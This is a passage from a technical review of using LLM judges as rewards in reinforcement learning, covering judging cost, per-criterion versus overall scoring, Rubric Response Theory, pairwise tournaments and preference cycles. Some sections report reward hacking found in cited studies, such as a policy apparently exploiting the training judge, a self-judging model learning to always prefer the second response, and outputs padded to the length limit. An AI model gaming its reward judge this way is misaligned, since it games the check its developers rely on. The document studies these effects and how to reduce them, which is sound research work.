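Yang and colleagues do not test what it was. One possibility is longer judge prompts, since each comparison contains two responses. The comparison prompts might also include more of each rollout. The absolute-scoring prompt has a slot for the rollout's answer, while the comparison prompts have a slot for a "candidate block" that the paper doesn't define. If this block included an agent's searches and the pages it read, the prompts would be much longer. But longer prompts would also slow down every additional tournament, and those took only about 4.5 hours each.

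Waiting between rounds is another possible explanation, but the run that compared all pairs is evidence against it, because that run had no rounds and was the slowest. If the tournaments for a group ran in parallel, the waiting would occur once, however many tournaments there were, and would be part of the 55 hours.

Changes in the rollouts could account for more of the gap. Each run trains its own model, and a model rewarded through comparisons may learn to search more often or write longer reports. The agents could take up to eight turns and open web pages, so these changes could add a lot of time before judging began. They could also explain why comparing all pairs took 15.5 hours longer than four tournaments, although both designs need 28 calls and 56 readings. Differences in how the software schedules the calls could have contributed too.

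This uncertainty affects the paper's claimed time saving from tournaments. Three tournaments took 20.8 hours (23.5 per cent) less than comparing all pairs. But four tournaments took 15.5 hours less, even though they made the same number of calls as comparing all pairs. Fewer calls therefore can't explain about three quarters of the saving. Each comparison design was also tested in only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

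### How much of a training step goes to judging?

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) times each stage of training separately for a 7-billion-parameter model that learns to answer medical questions. Each step takes about 40 seconds to generate responses, 60 to judge them and 15 to update the model, so judging takes about 52 per cent of the time. The judge has 32 billion parameters and runs on a separate group of GPUs reserved for it.

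The paper also works out what happens when the system sends each response to the judge as soon as it is ready and continues generating others in the meantime. The time per step is then

max(generation, judging) + update

which gives max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds. A judge that activates fewer of its parameters for each token takes 18 seconds instead of 60, and the step takes max(40, 18) + 15 = 55 seconds. Judging then adds nothing to the elapsed time, although the GPUs that run the judge still cost money.

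The formula assumes that judging overlaps perfectly with generation. Absolute scoring comes closest to this because the judge can start on any finished response, while a comparison has to wait for two responses and a group ranking for the slowest in the group. *RollPacker* (2025), a system for speeding up this kind of training, overlaps judging with generation, but the paper warns that this alone may not remove the bottleneck when the judge is an LLM. It also notes that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, such as a quarter, for the judge.

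Judging took most of the time in Bhattarai and colleagues' 2,048-response steps, and it can do so in very small runs too. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on one prompt per step, with six responses and a separate judge call for every criterion. Each run has at most 500 steps and lasts about 26 hours, or at least three minutes per step. According to the paper, most of this time goes to the judge calls, even though they are sent to a hosted service chosen for its speed.

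Judging takes a much smaller share of the time when rollouts are slow. *Dockerless* (2026) trains agents to fix software, and its judge is itself an agent that explores the code before deciding on a reward. Across 7,680 rollouts, generating one took an average of 2,308 seconds (about 38 minutes), and evaluating it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the method. Even the slowest method accounted for only 7.2 per cent of the total time per rollout, so making it twice as fast would have shortened the total by less than 4 per cent.

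## Is it worth judging each rubric criterion separately?

Judging each rubric criterion in its own call takes more calls than judging the whole rubric at once. Whether the extra calls improve the reward depends on what the judge returns and how the training system turns that into a single number.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two methods. In **explicit aggregation**, the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of those it meets:

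reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_R c_R) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_R)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9, and a response meets one by avoiding the mistake it describes.

In **implicit aggregation**, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. The judge itself decides how much each criterion counts.

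One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

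Suppose one response recommends 150 mEq and explains nothing. It meets one essential criterion and earns 1/5.3, or 0.19. Another applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data accurately and then recommends all 780 mEq. It meets one essential and one important criterion and earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. The dangerous recommendation therefore scores higher than the safe one. A judge that gives one overall score could penalise the dangerous dose heavily, but a developer would have no record of how the judge weighed the criteria.

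A third approach is to make one call per response and have the judge score every criterion in it. Bhattarai and colleagues use a judge that returns the points earned on each of 5 to 10 criteria, along with a brief justification, and the training system divides the total by the maximum. A formula can therefore combine the criteria without a separate call for each.

A formula can also distinguish responses more finely. The seven weights in the bicarbonate rubric allow 34 different rewards, while a whole-number score from 1 to 10 allows ten. Ties can still be common, because responses to the same prompt often meet the same criteria. On the science prompts that Gunjal and colleagues released, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found that 60 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt had the same weighted sum.

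### The first comparison

Gunjal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with both methods, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative improvements of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that scored responses without a rubric.

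They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer. The weights may not be the only reason explicit aggregation did worse. The two methods also differed in the number of calls and the judge's scale. Explicit aggregation used yes-or-no verdicts, while implicit aggregation used ten levels. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so that test could favour whichever model had better learned GPT-4o mini's preferences.

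In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9 per cent when the judge gave one overall score without a rubric, and 35.9 per cent when there was a rubric written with the help of a reference answer. A single call per response may therefore provide most of a rubric's benefit.

### What separate calls add

The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, which psychologists described in human raters as early as 1920. A rater who is impressed by one quality tends to rate other qualities too highly. Rao and Callison-Burch judge criteria separately by default, citing this effect and similar ones in LLM judges. In the bicarbonate example, a clear calculation might lead a judge to credit the response with a safety warning it doesn't contain.

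If each call covers only one criterion, earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. But the judge still sees the whole response each time, so fluent writing can influence every verdict.

Another argument for separate verdicts is that they are easier to audit. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* software records a reason for each verdict, and a developer can measure how reliably judges apply each criterion. When two judges graded reports from three research systems, they disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 per cent of those about enumeration or depth. A developer could then rewrite the less reliable criteria or give them less weight.

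Verdicts on individual criteria can also show what a model is learning. In Rao and Callison-Burch's 50-step training run, the average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint. Unlike an overall score, the verdicts showed that the largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, and that the model still failed some criteria on content and facts. But these verdicts don't require separate calls, because a judge can return a verdict and a reason for every criterion in one call.

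Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for scoring criteria individually. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, they partly cancel in the weighted sum. The variance of the error falls by a factor of

(w₁ + … + w_R)² / (w₁² + … + w_R²)

For the bicarbonate rubric this is 28.09/4.37, or 6.4, so the typical error in the reward is about 40 per cent of the typical error on one criterion. The paper points out that errors don't cancel if they affect all the criteria in the same way. Its judge scores every criterion in one call, so misreading one passage could affect several scores. Separate calls probably make the errors more independent, but the same model still reads the same response each time.

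A judge whose individual verdicts are consistent can still produce an unstable ranking. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge the same responses three times on the same criteria, with a separate call for each verdict. Any two verdicts on the same response and criterion agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the response pairs with different rewards kept their order when the weighted sums were recalculated from a new set of verdicts.

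The likely reason is that responses in a group usually differ on few criteria. Across the paper's datasets and models, 52 to 80 per cent of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. The ranking depends on the remaining criteria, and one changed verdict can reverse the order of two responses.

### Matched training runs

Yang and colleagues compare explicit aggregation, which uses a separate call for each criterion, with implicit aggregation. Both methods use the same prompts, rubrics, model and judge. The criterion scores and the overall score run from 0 to 10.

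They test both with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the trained models' scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench-Professional.

| Test | GRPO, per criterion | GRPO, one score | Dr. GRPO, per criterion | Dr. GRPO, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench, one epoch | 42.79 | 38.60 | 36.97 | 35.95 |
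| Deep Research Bench, two epochs | 41.20 | 32.14 | 37.51 | 37.38 |
| Deep Research Bench, one epoch, unseen evaluator | 24.71 | 30.49 | 30.14 | 28.08 |
| HealthBench-Professional | 50.55 | 50.39 | 49.31 | 49.98 |

With GRPO, the model trained on per-criterion scores led the model trained on one overall score by 4.19 points after one epoch (a pass through the training prompts) and by 9.06 after two. The lead grew because the overall-score model fell back to 32.14, almost exactly where it had started (32.13). The per-criterion model also got slightly worse in the second epoch.

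In these first two tests, Qwen2.5-72B was both the training judge and the evaluator. When Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the first-epoch reports, the order reversed, and the model trained on one overall score led by 5.78 points. Repeating this evaluation three times changed the scores by less than 0.1, so random variation in the evaluator can't explain the reversal. Per-criterion training may have taught the model to exploit weaknesses in the training judge. If so, the effect isn't general, because per-criterion scoring still led under Qwen3-30B when the optimiser was Dr. GRPO.

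Per-criterion scoring also did better in two more pairs of runs. In the pair that trained a 3-billion-parameter model, it led by 1.68 points after one epoch and 2.51 after two. In the pair that trained the original 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen3-30B as the judge, it led by 5.79 points after one epoch and 8.70 after two. The advantage appeared with all three combinations of model and judge, but each result comes from a single training run. The check with an unseen evaluator covered only the first combination.

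How the system combines the criterion scores may matter just as much. GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them, used the same kind of per-criterion scores as GRPO. It scored 40.61 after one epoch and 50.71 after two, while GRPO scored 41.20 after two. That 9.5-point difference is larger than any gap between per-criterion and overall scoring, and GDPO needed no extra judge calls.

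The Dr. GRPO results are harder to interpret because the two scoring methods put rewards on different scales. Unlike overall scoring, per-criterion scoring halves the sum of the rubric and format rewards. GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO doesn't do that division, so the factor halves the advantages.

Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite ranking, perhaps because their judge gave only a yes or no on each criterion, whereas Yang and colleagues' judge could give half the points for a half-met criterion. Yang and colleagues' prompt for overall scoring also told the judge to return only a number, so it had to weigh five to seven criteria without writing out any reasoning.

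Neither paper trains a model with the third arrangement, in which one call returns a score for every criterion. Their results therefore don't show whether separate calls helped or whether combining the scores with a formula would have been enough.

### Choosing which criteria to judge

When the score is a weighted sum of the criteria, a criterion that every response in a group meets doesn't affect the ranking, so the calls that checked it are wasted. If a system could predict which criteria would distinguish the responses, it could skip many of the others.

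*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proposes a method for this called **Rubric Response Theory** (RRT). It adapts a statistical model from educational testing, where some computerised exams choose each question based on how the student has done so far. RRT treats responses as students and criteria as questions.

Each criterion has two parameters. Its **difficulty**, b, is the quality at which a response has a 50 per cent chance of meeting it. Its **discrimination**, a, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

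P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The developers train it on earlier verdicts, and it can keep learning from new ones during reinforcement learning. Its predictions of difficulty are only moderately accurate, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with how often responses actually failed each criterion.

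RRT then estimates each response's quality, z, from the verdicts. It assumes that quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds the value of z that best fits both this assumption and the verdicts. If two criteria have equal discrimination, meeting the harder one raises the estimate more, and failing the easier one lowers it more. The estimate replaces the weighted sum as the reward.

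This also means the importance weights no longer affect the reward. A safety criterion that a physician considers essential could still have little effect on the reward if meeting it is only a weak sign of overall quality. The model assumes that every criterion becomes more likely to be met as a single underlying quality increases, which is doubtful for a rubric with criteria for both completeness and brevity.

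To decide what to judge next, RRT calculates how much a verdict on each remaining criterion would be expected to reveal about quality. The measure is **Fisher information**:

I(z) = a² × φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), where u = a(z − b)

φ is the height of the normal curve at u. The information is greatest when the criterion's difficulty equals the response's quality, so that the verdict could go either way. At that point it equals 2a²/π, or about 0.64a². Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the maximum. The information approaches zero when the response is almost certain to pass or fail.

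Because GRPO compares all the responses in a group, RRT adds up each criterion's information across all of them. It selects the criterion with the largest total, has the judge check every response on it, and updates the estimated qualities. It repeats these steps until it reaches its budget.

### A selection example

Suppose a group has four responses to the bicarbonate question, and the network has assigned these invented parameters to five of the criteria. The last two columns give the total information across the four responses.

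| Criterion | Discrimination | Difficulty | Before any verdict | After the first criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1 | 0 | 2.55 | already judged |
| Applies the formula | 1 | −0.9 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| Explains the partial correction | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.01 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Uses the patient's data | 1 | −2.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Before any judging, all four responses have an estimated quality of zero. The recommended-dose criterion has the highest total, 4 × 0.637 = 2.55, so the judge checks it first. Three responses pass, which raises their estimated quality to +0.51, and one fails, which lowers its estimate to −0.51.

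The criterion for applying the formula had the second-highest total at the start, but most of the responses now look good enough to pass it. RRT next selects the harder criterion, explaining the partial correction, which has become more informative because it is more likely to separate the three leading responses.

The criterion on patient data still ranks last. The model gives each of the three leading responses a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting it, and the fourth a 98 per cent chance. Checking it would take four calls and almost certainly return four passes.

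### What half the judging achieved

The main experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets of medical, scientific and general prompts. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, and GPT-5.5 gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion per call. Judging every criterion took about 7,700 calls per step on the medical dataset and 6,900 on one of the science datasets, or roughly 30 and 27 per response. At half the criterion budget, the totals fell by 49 per cent, to about 3,900 and 3,500.

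The trained models met the following shares of criteria on test prompts, averaged over the four datasets:

| Reward | Criteria judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | 73.4 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.1 |
| RRT | All | 74.6 |
| RRT | Random half | 73.0 |
| RRT | Half, chosen by Fisher information | within 0.1 of 73.4 |

With half the criteria, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging, but more than a point below RRT on the full rubric. Choosing criteria by Fisher information instead of at random improved RRT's score by only about 0.4 points. Most of RRT's improvement over the weighted sum with a random half of the criteria came from how it calculates the reward.

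This result may not carry over to other models. The half-budget training runs used only Qwen3.5-4B, where RRT scored 1.2 points above the weighted sum with every criterion judged, so it could lose some points without falling behind. In the same comparison, RRT scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it on Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition was also a single training run, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

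A separate analysis measured how closely the advantages from partial judging matched those from the full rubric. On responses from trained models, RRT could skip an average of 21.0 per cent of criteria and still reach a correlation of 95 per cent, while random selection could skip 10.0 per cent. Both figures are well below half, so the training runs at half the budget evidently used advantages that matched the full ones less closely.

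These savings are also measured against a baseline that uses many tokens, because it judges every criterion in a separate call. On the medical dataset, judging half the criteria still took about 5.7 million input tokens per step. The average call had 1,137 input tokens, including the prompt, the response and one criterion. If listing all 30 criteria added another 1,500 tokens, judging each of the 256 responses in one call would take about 0.7 million, an eighth as many. Judging all the criteria together could therefore be better than selecting some to judge separately, provided the halo effect didn't make the verdicts much worse.

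### Waiting between criteria

RRT adds waiting time because it needs the verdicts on one criterion before it can select the next. For a rubric of 30 criteria, judging half of them takes about 15 rounds of calls, while full judging can send all 30 at once.

Even so, the median judging time per step fell by about half, from 1,457 to 735 seconds on the medical dataset and from 1,516 to 771 on the science dataset. Total step time fell by 23.5 and 28.7 per cent respectively. The system sent only eight judge requests at a time, so most calls had to queue even with full judging. The medical timings imply about 1.5 seconds per call. With enough capacity to run every call at once, full judging would take about 1.5 seconds and 15 rounds of selection about 23, so selection would be slower, though it would still save money.

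Some steps also became much slower. On the science dataset, the slowest tenth of steps each took more than 7,844 seconds with half the judging budget, compared with 3,169 seconds with full judging. The paper doesn't explain this, but a delayed call can hold up every later round for its group. The medical dataset had no such increase.

A system can avoid the rounds by ranking the criteria once, before any judging, and sending the best ones together. In the correlation analysis, this fixed selection left 19.3 per cent of criteria unjudged on responses from trained models, compared with 21.0 per cent when the system updated its choice after every criterion. On responses from untrained models, the fixed selection left 19.6 per cent unjudged, compared with 18.5 per cent with updating. Updating therefore adds little, at least at that level of accuracy, and a developer whose judge has spare capacity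 could do without it.

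## Do comparisons give a better training reward than absolute scores?

Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 judge calls, while giving each response one absolute score takes eight. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the judge ranks responses more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time.

### Score compression

Zhang and colleagues argue that absolute scores become less useful as the model improves. Its responses become more similar in quality, so the judge scores them within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The judge's random errors don't shrink as much, so they account for a growing share of the differences between scores.

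Suppose a judge overrates the first of four responses by 0.04, underrates the last by 0.04 and scores the other two correctly. The table shows the effect of these errors early in training, when the responses differ widely, and late in training, when the true differences are a tenth as large.

| Response | Early quality | Early score | Early advantage | Late quality | Late score | Late advantage |
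|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −1.32 | 0.82 | 0.86 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | +1.32 | 0.88 | 0.84 | −1.00 |

A perfect judge would produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 in both groups. The early group's advantages are close to these, but in the late group the worst response gets +1.00 and the best gets −1.00. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which has fallen from 0.197 to 0.01, so a score difference of 0.01 now changes the advantage about 20 times as much as it did in the early group.

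Zhang and colleagues give an example of the problem from one prompt in a training run. They had the judge score every rollout in the group several times, and the scores for a single rollout varied about as much as the scores for different rollouts. The spread within the group includes the judge's noise, so little of it can come from real differences between rollouts. If the noise had a standard deviation 80 per cent as large as the group's, for example, it would account for 64 per cent of the group's variance. Because this is only one prompt, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

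Comparisons also magnify small differences between responses. If the judge picks a winner in every pair and its choices are consistent, four responses always have win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, even if the responses are almost identical. Dr. GRPO reduces the weight of groups with nearly equal scores by skipping the division by the standard deviation, and it needs no comparisons. The case for comparisons therefore depends on whether judges can order similar responses more accurately when they see them together.

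### How accurately do judges score and compare?

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well LLM judges pick the best of several responses to a prompt. No model is trained, but GRPO also needs a judge that can rank responses to the same prompt. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

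GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the responses were good or all were bad, which GRPO ignores. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores 66.5 per cent of the time, while their reference scores were equal 16.1 per cent of the time.

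Recalibrating the scores can't break ties, because a formula that maps each score to a new one gives equal scores the same new value. If the formula preserves the order of the scores, it can't correct a wrong ranking either.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly and checked the results against its separate scores for the same responses.

| Result on 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
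|---|---|---|
| Tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, among pairs not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference favoured one response. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9 per cent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent, so GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. Accuracy was 66.3 per cent where the reference scores were closest and 94.1 per cent where they were furthest apart. The overall figures are somewhat higher because 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy ones, each with a deliberately unhelpful response.

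In the same paper, Landesberg ran a smaller test that had the opposite result. The judges had to choose the best of four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, scoring achieved 26.2 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, and comparing all pairs achieved 12.3 per cent. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 per cent. Comparing all pairs also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring.

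These samples are small, and the GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the main test, where its scores achieved only 21.0 per cent. Still, this smaller test is closer to group-based training than the 7,000 separate pairs, because the judge's verdicts on all the pairs had to form a ranking.

The judge's ability may matter more than the judging format. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, absolute scores from GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4 per cent of the possible improvement, while scores from the open model Llama-3.3-70B achieved 18.6 per cent.

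*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares three judging formats on a very different task. The judges read descriptions of flights in LunarLander, a simulation in which a program controls a landing spacecraft. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, or ranked a whole group at once. The simulation's own numerical reward determined the correct order. The table shows how often each format identified the better flight, with ties counting as half.

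| Judge | Scoring | Group ranking | Pairwise comparison | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ties again explain much of the difference. Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking but slightly worse at scoring, because it gave so many descriptions the same score. It gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

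Some of the apparent errors were reasonable judgments. The judges often preferred a spacecraft standing motionless on the pad, but the simulation withheld its landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention this rule.

The results for close pairs weaken the argument from score compression. Comparisons were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scores when one flight was clearly better, but all three formats were near chance when the flights were almost equal. GPT-5 did better than chance on Landesberg's closest pairs, but its accuracy was only 66.3 per cent.

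Yu shows how this limits training. In a version of LunarLander where the spacecraft had to land on the left half of the pad, all the rewards came from Flash-Lite's rankings of flight descriptions. In all five runs, at least 97 per cent of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27 per cent of flights landed successfully, compared with 92 per cent when the comparisons contained no errors. Early in training, nearly all flights crash, and the judge picked the better of two similar crashes only 53 per cent of the time.

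### A training test with five runs per method

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, compare the formats in reinforcement learning on ordinary chatbot prompts. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. They tested five rewards:

- **PW** (pointwise) is an absolute score from 1 to 10.
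- **LW** (listwise) is based on one ranking of the whole group, with evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best response to −1 for the worst.
- **PREF** is the win rate after the judge has compared every pair.
- **ELO** uses the same comparisons to calculate ratings like those of chess players, so beating a strong response counts for more than beating a weak one.
- **TCR** (topological consensus rewards), the paper's own method, removes contradictory comparisons before counting wins and losses.

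The table gives the trained models' results on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts, MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, and WritingBench uses writing tasks. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 | 6.74 | 7.95 |
| PW | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 | 7.39 | 8.12 |
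| LW | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 8.24 |
| PREF | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 | 7.10 | 8.44 |
| ELO | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 | 6.79 | 8.32 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 | 7.54 | 8.56 |

On Arena-Hard, models trained on win rates scored 3.2 points higher than models trained on absolute scores, which did no better than the untrained model. With five runs per method, the gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the benchmarks, and neither was the training judge, so the lead doesn't come from overfitting to that judge.

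On MT-Bench, however, absolute scores did better than win rates on both turns. Liu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to random errors in the comparisons. The results were similar in a second set of runs, which used the smaller Qwen3-8B and a related optimiser called GSPO. Win rates led by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.53 on WritingBench, but trailed on the first turn of MT-Bench.

The judge also got more guidance for comparisons than for scoring. In the main experiment, the comparison prompt had five weighted criteria and 25 tips, while the scoring prompt had a short list of general qualities. But when Liu and colleagues cut the comparison prompt to a few lines, training on win rates still reached 51.2 on Arena-Hard, so the extra guidance doesn't explain the lead.

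Comparing all pairs also took more judge calls than scoring each response once, and no run spent those extra calls on repeated scores.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models did much better when trained on tournament results than on absolute scores, but part of that lead may come from the extra material their comparison judge saw.

### Preference cycles

Comparisons can contradict each other in a way that scores can't. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a **preference cycle**. Liu and colleagues had several models compare all six pairs in groups of four responses. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle in 5.0 per cent of groups, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2 per cent. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce at least one in 62.5 per cent.

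Larger groups have more chances for a cycle, because a group of eight contains 56 sets of three responses, while a group of four contains four such sets. In the paper's simulations of groups of 8 to 12 responses, 94.7 per cent of groups contained a cycle even when each comparison had a 90 per cent chance of being right.

A cycle can make good and bad responses harder to separate. Suppose the correct order of five responses is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except one, in which it prefers E to B. B then has two wins, the same as C, and E has one, the same as D. TCR repairs this in three steps, with no further judge calls:

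1. It looks for an order of the responses that contradicts as few of the judge's verdicts as possible. Here that order is A, B, C, D, E, which contradicts only the verdict that E beats B.
2. It discards the contradicted verdicts.
3. It rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

| Response | Wins | Advantage from win rate | Wins minus losses after removal | Advantage after removal |
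|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1.83 | 4 | +1.63 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.41 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −0.91 | −2 | −0.82 |
| E | 1 | −0.91 | −3 | −1.22 |

Judging by the other nine verdicts, the tenth is probably wrong, so the ties between B and C and between D and E disappear. Finding the best order is slow for large sets, so TCR uses a shortcut. It puts any unbeaten response at the top and any winless one at the bottom, then repeats this with the rest. If there are none of either, it places the response with the most wins minus losses next. This takes less than a millisecond for a group of eight, but it can miss the best order. In the example, B and C are tied on wins minus losses once A has been placed first. If TCR picked C next, it would discard two verdicts, one of which was correct.

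In the simulations with groups of eight, 76.3 per cent of the discarded verdicts were wrong. The simulations assume that a true order exists and that every comparison is equally likely to go wrong. A real judge might also produce a cycle by preferring one response for accuracy, another for clarity and a third for completeness, and TCR would then discard a legitimate preference.

The evidence that cycle removal improves the trained model is weaker than the evidence for comparisons. TCR scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, about twice the standard error of the difference, and 0.6 points higher with the smaller model. When Liu and colleagues compared judge prompts, they reported new figures for the same prompt, model and optimiser. Both methods scored about a point lower (51.8 and 50.6).

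TCR also changes the reward only in groups that contain a cycle. In other groups it discards nothing, and wins minus losses give the same advantages as win rates if ties count as half a win. Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 6.7 per cent of groups of four with the prompt used in the main runs. The share may be higher in training, where responses are more alike and groups can be larger.

Liu and colleagues also tried HodgeRank, an established method that gives each response a number so that the differences between numbers match the judge's verdicts as closely as possible. When the judge has compared every pair, that number is wins minus losses, divided by the group size. HodgeRank should therefore produce nearly the same advantages as win rates, but it scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6 for win rates. A 0.9-point gap between two nearly identical rewards suggests that much of TCR's 1.3-point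 lead could be chance, so the lead isn't conclusive. Removing cycles takes almost no extra compute, though, so a developer who already compares every pair loses little by trying it.

### Position bias and distracting features

Yu proves that if the order of presentation doesn't depend on the content of the responses, position bias adds random variation to the update but doesn't change its average direction. In LunarLander, the final score was 262 when training used error-free comparisons, 250 when position bias reversed about a quarter of them, and 70 when random errors reversed the same share. Errors confined to comparisons between nearly equal flights also did little harm, with a final score of 258.

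These results apply to a judge that doesn't change. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead train Qwen3-8B both to write responses and to judge them. The model generates four responses to each prompt and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. Each response's reward depends on its win rate, and the model also earns a reward for judgments that agree with the overall ranking.

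Without the swapping, the model came to prefer whichever response came second. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, was 54.0 per cent after training, compared with 59.9 per cent with swapping and 52.4 per cent before training. The reward for consistency is a likely cause of the preference, because if the order never changes, a judge that always picks the second response produces a perfectly consistent ranking and earns the full reward. Swapping the order within the four comparisons prevents this without adding calls.

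Comparisons may also be more easily swayed by features that don't make a response better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) found that such features changed the outcome of pairwise comparisons more often than they changed absolute scores. If two responses are equally good, coarse scores will often be equal too, but a judge that has to break the tie may choose the response with the more confident tone. The model being trained would then learn to adopt that tone.

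Absolute scores don't prevent this kind of exploitation. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical questions with rubric-based absolute scores. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of responses that reached the 4,000-character limit rose from 4.2 per cent before training to 97.0 per cent after it. Comparisons had a similar effect in *SERL* when Ou and colleagues turned off a rule that ignores comparisons between responses of very different lengths and gives shorter winners more credit. Average summary length rose above 1,000 tokens within a few steps, whereas it stayed at around 600 with the rule.

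### What win rates leave out

A win counts the same whether it is narrow or overwhelming. Yu gives an example with two actions, one of which always earns 0. The other earns 1 90 per cent of the time and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins nine comparisons out of ten, so a reward based on wins favours it despite its lower average. A style of medical answer that is usually a little better but occasionally dangerous would pose the same problem.

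Absolute scores don't necessarily solve this in GRPO. When Yu gave GRPO the exact numerical rewards in this example, it still settled on the worse action in all 20 runs. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is large when the group contains a −20, so the penalty shrinks. Only a version without the division chose the better action. A developer who cares about rare disasters therefore needs absolute scores, a different optimiser, and a judge that gives the disaster a very low score.

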